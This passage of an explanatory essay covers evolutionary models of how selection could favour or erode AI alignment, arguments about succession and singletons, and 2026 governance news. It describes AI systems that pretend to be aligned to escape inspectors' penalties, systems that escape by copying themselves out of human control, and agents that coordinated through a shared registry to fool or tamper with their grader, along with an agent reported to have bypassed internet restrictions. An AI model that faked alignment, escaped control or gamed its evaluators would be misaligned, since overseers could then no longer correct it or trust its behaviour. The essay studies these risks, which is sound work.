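In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao, finance researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, start from Samuel Butler's more hopeful idea that dependence on people would make machines treat them well. They show that dependence alone isn't enough. If helpful systems make humanity richer, and humanity then supports all AI systems equally, the unhelpful ones get the same support without giving up anything in return. Helpfulness spreads only if humans direct some of their support to the systems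 that helped.

That support could be most valuable after a disaster. Systems in one lineage share software and data centres, so a single fault, power shortage or shutdown can hit all of them at once. A lineage that helps humans makes fewer copies of itself in ordinary times, but it can recover sooner after a failure if humans restore the helpful systems first.

Let *f* be the share of a lineage's systems that help humans at any time, which the model treats as an inherited trait. Let *p* be the probability of a shared failure in each period. In a normal period, aligned systems multiply by a₁ and self-directed ones by b₁. After a failure they multiply by a₂ and b₂. The lineage's long-run growth rate is then

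(1 − p) × ln[f·a₁ + (1 − f)·b₁] + p × ln[f·a₂ + (1 − f)·b₂]

The growth rate uses logarithms because growth compounds. A lineage that triples four times and then loses 90% of its copies ends up with 8.1 times its original number, far less than its average growth per period would suggest. Selection favours the value of *f* that maximises this growth rate.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that 80% of periods are normal, and that in these self-directed systems multiply by 3 and aligned ones by 2. In the other 20% there is a failure. Self-directed systems then multiply by 0.1, which means that 90% of them disappear, while aligned ones multiply by 1.5 because humans restore them. The growth rate is

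0.8 × ln(3 − f) + 0.2 × ln(0.1 + 1.4f)

It peaks where a slightly larger aligned share would gain as much after failures as it lost in normal periods:

0.2 × 1.4/(0.1 + 1.4f) = 0.8/(3 − f)

This gives *f* = 0.54, so selection favours a lineage in which about 54% of systems help humans. The last column of the table gives the results if humans restore systems carelessly, so that self-directed systems multiply by 1.0 after a failure instead of 0.1.

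| Lineage (illustration) | Normal period | After a failure | Four normal periods and one failure | The same, with careless restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All self-directed | × 3 | × 0.1 | × 8.1 | × 81 |
| 54% aligned | × 2.46 | × 0.86 | × 31 | × 46 |
| All aligned | × 2 | × 1.5 | × 24 | × 24 |

With careful restoration, the mixed lineage does best and the self-directed one does worst, although self-directed systems leave more copies in an average period (2.42, compared with 1.9). With careless restoration, the self-directed lineage wins easily and the favoured share of aligned systems falls to zero. That share reaches zero once self-directed systems keep about 64% of their numbers after a failure, because the protection aligned systems provide against failures no longer makes up for leaving fewer copies.

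### Two thresholds

Lo and Zhao derive a general formula for the favoured share when humans only restore systems and don't otherwise reward them. Let *c* be the fraction of its resources that a system gives up by helping. Let *s* be humans' accuracy, so that they restore an aligned system with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. Let *h* be a lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of humans' ability to restore it. Then

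favoured share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)h/(2s − 1)

or zero if this is negative, and never more than 100%. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second subtracts what self-directed systems get from human mistakes, and the third subtracts what the lineage can do for itself.

If failures occur in 2% of periods and helping carries a 10% penalty, the share can't exceed 20%, even with perfect accuracy and complete dependence on humans. At 95% accuracy, it is about 15%. If the lineage can also restore itself a tenth as well as humans can, the share drops to about 4%.

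With the same failure rate and cost, the favoured share is zero unless humans are more than about 85.5% accurate, even if the lineage can't restore itself at all. The share is also zero once a lineage can restore itself about 20% as well as humans can, however accurate humans are. AI systems can therefore lose this reason to help humans before they become fully independent of them.

Regular rewards promote alignment better than rescue does. If humans also give helpful systems extra resources in normal times, selection favours full alignment as long as helpful systems can expect to receive enough more than unhelpful ones to make up for what they lose by helping. If humans identify helpful systems with 95% accuracy and helping takes 10% of a system's normal earnings, a reward of about 11% of those earnings would be enough. Lo and Zhao compare this condition to Hamilton's rule, with accuracy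 in place of relatedness.

### How the insurance lapses

Selection can push a lineage past either threshold. A lineage could put resources into its own backups and repair systems instead of helping humans. In the model, the resources go to whichever option gives more protection for the same amount, so alignment can hold steady while backup technology slowly improves, then vanish abruptly when the technology passes a critical point.

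Growth in the AI population can have the same effect without any new technology. If humans can restore only a fixed number of systems, each system's share of that help shrinks as the population grows. If the population can keep growing without human help, alignment eventually disappears for good.

Human accuracy may not last either. Checking which systems have been helpful takes effort, but the benefits of helpful AI are a public good, so people who never check can enjoy them too. Lo and Zhao model people who check and people who don't, and assume that children take after their parents. If everyone shares the benefits equally, the checkers have fewer descendants and die out, and alignment disappears too. If checkers keep some of the benefit for themselves, they can take over instead, but only if enough people are already checking to make AI systems behave well.

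It seems odd to treat checking as an inherited trait, since people can learn to check, pay inspectors or pass laws within a few years. But there is still a free-rider problem, because a company that saves money by not auditing its AI systems benefits when other companies audit theirs.

### Enough alignment to survive

Selection might preserve some alignment, but too little for humans to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity makes the human population grow, that self-directed activity makes it shrink, and that both effects strengthen as AI systems become more numerous relative to people. If self-directed activity does as much harm as aligned activity does good, and these effects can grow without limit, at least half of AI activity must be aligned for humans to survive, well above the 20% ceiling in the earlier example. An AI population that could outgrow humans without their help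 would then keep doing some good for people while the human population fell towards zero.

The two populations also affect each other. More people can restore more systems, which makes alignment more valuable and so helps people flourish. Decline is self-reinforcing in the same way. In 1,000 simulated histories with the same starting point, alignment reached the level humans needed within ten human generations in 52%, depending on when failures occurred. In one history where humans thrived, AI systems suffered five shared failures in the first human generation, which slowed their growth while people built up their capacity to help. In another, where humans died out, AI systems suffered only one shared failure in that generation.

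An AI population that can't restore itself at all is less dangerous and, under the model's assumptions, can't drive the human population to zero. As humans decline, each failure destroys more of the AI population, and humans can recover once it has collapsed.

Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 random combinations of plausible-looking values for completely dependent AI systems. Only 2.4% gave enough alignment for human survival. Adding a reward in normal times of 20% of earnings raised this to 36%. Making failures more frequent, alignment cheaper, humans more accurate and the required share smaller together raised it to 99.7%. They warn that these percentages aren't probabilities, because nobody knows the realistic ranges.

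### Penalties and what follows them

While humans control which systems run, they can restrict the ones that behave badly instead of relying on insurance. Lo and Zhao analyse this with four types of system: one that is openly self-directed, one that complies by helping humans, one that pretends to be aligned, and one that escapes by copying itself where humans have no control. Inspectors misjudge openly self-directed and compliant systems 10% of the time, and any system they judge to be self-directed loses a fixed share of its copies. Complying reduces a system's copies by 10%, pretending by 15% and escaping by 20%.

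This table shows how many copies each type makes, compared with a self-directed system that nobody penalises:

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Pretending | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Systems that really comply do best only when the penalty for selfishness is between about 12 and 56%. If the penalty is lower, selfish systems still have the advantage. A higher penalty favours systems that only pretend to comply, because inspectors never catch them but sometimes punish compliant systems by mistake.

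Better inspection widens that range. By the same formula, if inspectors misjudged only 5% of systems, selection would favor compliance at any penalty above about 11%, including complete deletion. So people who want to select for benevolence may gain more from improving their tests than from punishing failure more severely. This assumes pretending doesn't become easier as AI systems become more capable, which it might.

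Even genuine alignment can become less common once controls end. If humans then restore systems indiscriminately and helping reduces a system's copies by 5% per AI generation, a fully aligned lineage falls to about 8% of its former size relative to a self-directed rival after 50 AI generations, assumed here to equal one human generation. This decline happens only if the controls left some self-directed systems in existence or new ones can arise.

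Alignment can also erode slowly enough that a human generation of good behaviour misleads people about the eventual outcome. Lo and Zhao simulated removing controls from three AI populations that those controls had made highly aligned. With 50 AI generations per human generation, the aligned share averaged at least 87% in all three populations over the first human generation without controls. But one population was heading for 20%, below the 33% that humans needed in that simulation.

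### Rules that people sometimes let slide

Selection depends on what people reward, which may differ from the rules they announce. The companion paper *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models this with a lineage whose members must choose between finishing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. Only members that finished the task reproduce in 80% of generations, and only those that obeyed the rule reproduce in the other 20%. A lineage whose members all pursue the task dies out the first time people reward obedience. The fastest-growing lineage has 80% of its members pursue the task and 20% obey the rule, matching how often people reward each choice.

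By the same reasoning, if breaking a rule is advantageous 1% of the time, selection favours a lineage that breaks it 1% of the time, which would be far too often for a rule against seizing power. Selection favours perfect obedience only if breaking the rule is never advantageous.

Brennan and colleagues suggest letting AI systems learn such trade-offs through experience with people, which they call socialisation. The more of this experience a system has had, the longer later training that rewards only task completion takes to undo its effects. But violations can start well before the system's general tendency has changed, and a system with a short memory is easier to corrupt. They add that systems can learn bad conduct just as effectively from a badly designed environment. For violations that could end everything, they consider building in an absolute prohibition. Later experience couldn't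 erode it, but it also couldn't adapt if it turned out to be mistaken.

### What the models leave out

Harris assumes that AI systems don't communicate, form alliances, merge their code or adjust their designs based on what they observe about humans. His model also requires AI lineages to form a tree, but real ones are less tree-like because developers copy each other. Lo and Zhao assume that systems in a lineage choose independently whether to help, because the insurance comes from having some systems that help and some that don't at the same time.

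The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests that neither assumption is safe. Brennan and colleagues report that about 1,200 agents, each in a supposedly isolated computing environment, found a software registry they could all reach and used it as a message board. Much of their activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, but investigators also found agents that refused to take part or helped others for no benefit.

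If all the systems in a lineage act together, the lineage can't hedge, and selection favours either complete alignment or none. In the illustration above, with careful restoration, it would favour complete alignment, but it would favour none if self-directed systems kept more than about 30% of their numbers after a failure. If the systems acted independently, some alignment would remain until that share reached 64%.

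Neither model includes motives. Alignment in Lo and Zhao's sense is behaviour that helps humans but reduces how often a system is copied, and a system could behave that way out of concern or habit. The motive matters less while helping gains the system more copies than it loses. Once that changes, selection works against the behaviour whatever the motive. The models also leave out the companies that decide what to build. A company might keep a helpful but unprofitable system running, or copy a harmful one because it sells.

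Nobody has tested either model on real AI systems. Brennan and colleagues experimented on small neural networks, and they say their results don't establish whether language models in use would behave the same way. The value of the insurance depends on how often shared failures happen, and Lo and Zhao have no record of past ones from which to estimate that.

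## Could humanity agree on such a choice and keep to it?

Even if people had a reliable test for benevolence, they would have to agree to use it and to stop anyone building successors that failed it. They would have to keep doing this indefinitely, since alignment can erode once controls end. Richard Sutton, who welcomes AI successors, thinks the matter is largely beyond our control.

### Sutton's case that succession is inevitable

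In *Richard Sutton*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel, he argues in four steps:

1. No government or organisation represents humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

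Sutton concludes that succession, either to AI or to AI-augmented humans, is inevitable. He accepts that the outcome could be good or bad, which leaves some room for choice. To avoid succession, people would have to halt the research, stop short of superintelligence, or keep superintelligent systems from gaining power. To choose their successors, they would need a way to decide together and enforce the decision. A company that built the first superintelligence might also choose the system's character, but then a few executives and engineers would be choosing for everyone.

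People can sometimes act together without a common government, though Sutton's argument assumes they can't. Nobody represents humanity today, and his argument also assumes that nobody ever will. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi gives the international campaign to limit CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as an example of people acting together. He also gives an example that supports Sutton. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two fought over it. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, though most people would probably not have chosen this. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition produces and almost nobody would have chosen.

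Given enough time, researchers will probably work out how intelligence works. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that Sutton put the chance of something like human-level AI at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040. He told Patel that we would understand the minds we designed in a way that we don't understand our children's. If so, choosing a successor would become easier, because engineers could predict the character of what they built. But developers now train systems they don't understand, and they might reach superintelligence that way.

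Whether researchers stop at human-level AI depends mostly on whether anyone can make them all stop. If nobody can, any developer that stops gives its rivals the lead. Countries do sometimes give up an advantage. As Assadi notes, many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. But superintelligence might decide wars, so giving it up would be a far greater sacrifice.

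Sutton's claim about power is the least certain. Among humans, the cleverest people rarely rule, because power also depends on wealth, numbers, law and armed force. The gap in intelligence between humans and chimpanzees is a more worrying comparison. But superintelligent systems might not want power, or people might find ways to keep it from them.

Patel accepted all four steps but still wanted to influence what followed. He said parents shouldn't plan their children's careers but can teach them to be honest and to refuse harmful requests. Sutton asked whether there were any values everyone could agree on, then suggested that change should be voluntary. This was a large concession, because people can refuse a change only if someone can protect them.

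### What a singleton would have to do

Bostrom's answer to unwanted competition is a singleton, which he defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It must be able to prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and to control major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A dictatorship could qualify, but so could a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligent machine, or a moral code that spread everywhere because its followers favoured one another. A world government would not qualify if independent space colonies existed.

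A singleton could restrain selection by changing which variants succeed. In the earlier example, taxes that lowered the rivals' offspring from 1.05 to 1.00 each would let the music-lovers keep their share. With AI, a singleton would have to know about every large training run, forbid the ones it disapproved of, and find unauthorised copies. It would also have to stop its own officials and machines from gradually changing its aims.

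Such an authority would also have to last. One with a 1% chance of collapsing each year has a 37% chance of surviving a century, but only about one chance in 23,000 of surviving a thousand years. For an even chance of surviving a million years, the yearly risk would have to be about one in 1.4 million. Bostrom thinks a singleton might become permanently stable if surveillance and mind control let it prevent every internal challenge. He judged it more likely than not that one would eventually form, partly because human societies have grown from bands to states to international bodies. Assadi points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world.

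### Why a partial coalition may fail

Suppose that countries with 90% of the world's computing power agree to build only AI systems that pass strict tests. The tests slow the growth of their computing power to 10% a year, while everyone else's grows by 30%. The outsiders overtake the coalition after about 13 years. The coalition could prevent this by cutting off the outsiders' supply of chips or by threatening them with force, but it would then be claiming powers close to a singleton's.

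The members also have to trust each other. Assadi describes a commitment problem between states that would rather not fight. They might agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and divide the disputed resources accordingly. But the stronger country could then use its gains to demand more. An AI agreement has a similar weakness, because the first member to break it may become too strong to punish. One remedy proposed for climate treaties is for each country to deposit a large sum that it loses if it cheats. This would do little to deter a government that expected superintelligence to make it supreme.

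Inspection can fail too. In 2015 a programming contest asked entrants to write software for checking nuclear warheads that looked correct but was designed to give false results. The winning program, which Assadi describes, could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Inspectors of AI systems might face similar tricks in far more complicated software.

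A group might not need anyone else's agreement if defence were much easier than attack. Assadi suggests that hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because farmers couldn't reach them by sea. An equally safe coalition could choose its own successors, but it would have no say over anyone else's.

### Tyranny, permanent mistakes and divided opinion

Bostrom thinks the main danger of creating a singleton is that it might be a bad one. When one country adopts ruinous policies, its rivals may overtake it, some of its people may leave, and reformers can point to better-run countries. None of these checks would help under a bad singleton. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind, and might be more stable as a result. So the stability that would let a good choice last would also preserve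 a bad one. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might maintain a variety of societies as a safeguard, but this would work only if those societies were free to do things the singleton disliked.

Sutton also opposes central control. He compares calls to pause AI, or to align it with people's goals, to controls on speech and trade. In the abstract of a talk, *The future of AI*, he recommends "decentralized cooperation" instead, though BetaKit reports that he admits humans are often bad at it. Cooperation without a central authority works best where people can watch each other. In the Turkish town of Alanya, another of Assadi's examples, fishers divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them, and moved along one spot each day. If someone took the wrong spot, the fisher whose turn it was would soon find them there. It is much harder to catch someone training a dangerous AI system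 in a closed data centre.

It is also unclear who could speak for humanity, because even a fair vote might not settle what people want. Suppose the world divides into three equal groups with these preferences:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Enhanced humans | AI | No successor |
| B | AI | No successor | Enhanced humans |
| C | No successor | Enhanced humans | AI |

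Suppose two thirds of people prefer enhanced humans to AI, two thirds prefer AI to no successor, and two thirds prefer no successor to enhanced humans. If people vote on two options at a time, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. The French mathematician Condorcet described this problem in the 18th century. Future people have the most at stake, but they can't vote.

### Should we expect to control our descendants?

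Robin Hanson doubts that we should want this kind of control, which earlier generations never had over us. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), he responds to the argument that knowing how an AI was trained does little to help us predict what it will want in new circumstances. He objects that the same reasoning would count against any descendants who differed from us, including human ones. In a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, he was wary of the global control needed to stop every team from creating descendants without approved values. He wrote that we teach children our values, but the idea of brainwashing them until they can't question those values often revolts us. Still, he allowed that people should consider "value totalitarianism" among their options.

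Hanson also argues in *AIs will be our mind children* (Quillette, 2023) that human-level AIs would be "literally our descendants". He thinks fighting them would be an evolutionary mistake, because natural selection favours instincts that help descendants, even strange descendants. But those instincts evolved because descendants carry their ancestors' genes, and AIs wouldn't carry ours. Even if selection did favour helping AIs, that wouldn't make it right.

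His historical point is stronger. Much of modern life would appall a medieval peasant, and most of us are glad that she couldn't prevent it. But her descendants still had human bodies and human parents, which probably kept their values within limits that might not apply to AI. In Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars*, an account of a debate with Hanson, another speaker worries about AIs that want only profit, and Hanson replies that people already want profit. But almost all people also want other things.

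Earlier generations had some influence over later ones, through religions and constitutions that lasted for centuries, but they lacked tools that we may soon have. Assadi notes that AI systems needn't age, might preserve complex values indefinitely, and could perhaps return to an earlier state if their goals drifted. So our ancestors' lack of control is weak evidence that control will remain impossible. It is a better reason to hesitate before using such control, since we have benefited from our ancestors' inability to fix our values in advance.

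### Losing the choice without a fight

People could also lose the choice through a series of decisions that each seemed sensible. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people largely because they depend on people. Pay for labour accounts for about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending for about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. If AI systems did most of this work, institutions would have less reason to look after people, and strikes and protests would put less pressure on them.

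Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy grows fivefold while labour's share of it falls from 60% to 15%. Total wages rise by a quarter, so workers are better off in absolute terms, but their share of income has fallen by three quarters, so they have less influence over what the economy produces. If labour's share falls to 6% instead, total wages halve, and people without other income might struggle to afford the land and energy that AI systems also use.

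Voters could try to stop this by redistributing wealth or protecting jobs. But companies that gain from replacing workers could spend some of their profits on changing laws and opinions, which would help them replace more workers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, because both have less need of their citizens. Norway's example suggests that such a state needn't neglect its people, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil. Protections may therefore work better if people establish them before AI does most jobs.

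AI traits can also spread without anyone choosing to copy them. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it online, and these became training data for later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies, and that developers now usually try to prevent it.

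*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. Mass unemployment might instead cause unrest or lead governments to restrict AI. That would give people more time, but they would still need a way to choose.

*Instrumental succession* (2026), by Preston Estep, describes a similar loss of control inside AI companies. Researchers have long worried that almost any goal would give an AI a reason to protect itself, improve itself and acquire resources. Estep thinks that today's language models have no lasting goal, but that their owners already do these things for them by guarding them against theft, upgrading them, and buying chips and energy. As the owners delegate this work to AI, they also hand over control. He compares this to a car that learns to drive by copying its driver and gradually takes over, until the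 driver's controls no longer work.

A handover could happen without any single step looking like one. A company that delegated 10% of its remaining decisions each year would still make 90% of its decisions after one year, but only 35% after ten years and 10% after 22.

Estep's evidence includes the large share of Anthropic's code that Claude now writes. But writing code is different from deciding what to build, so this is better evidence of how quickly people delegate labour than of how much authority they have given up. He proposes merging the major AI systems into a singleton and continuing to merge humans with AI. He argues that a singleton would have no rivals and so no need to expand destructively. Even if it didn't need to expand for its own safety, it could still want resources for other purposes, and nobody would be able to correct its mistakes after the merger.

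Bentham's Bulldog would rather people deliberately handed power to AIs than let a haphazard mix of humans and AIs emerge on its own. People would then have chosen the outcome, though they might not get to make any choices after that.

### What companies and governments had agreed by October 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.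 Evaluators could find out what a company was building, but a voluntary promise to admit them gives them no legal power to stop it.

Companies sometimes pause AI development voluntarily. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* describes one such pause in September. A pause like this does control what gets built, but only at one company and only for as long as that company wants. Competition also weakens such restraint. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

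On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar*. An auditor might discover that a company was building a dangerous system, but the accord is voluntary, so nobody could use it to make the company stop.

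Control over copying is even further off, because anyone can download an open-weight model and its developer can't recall the copies. Meta, which signed the accord, had released one in August (Hindustan Times, *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*), and China's Xiaomi, which didn't sign, released others in September (SiliconANGLE, *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*).

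After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline helped them avoid misunderstandings, but they didn't agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972. A comparable agreement on AI would have to restrict which systems each country trained and copied, and let each inspect the other. Trump has said that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*.
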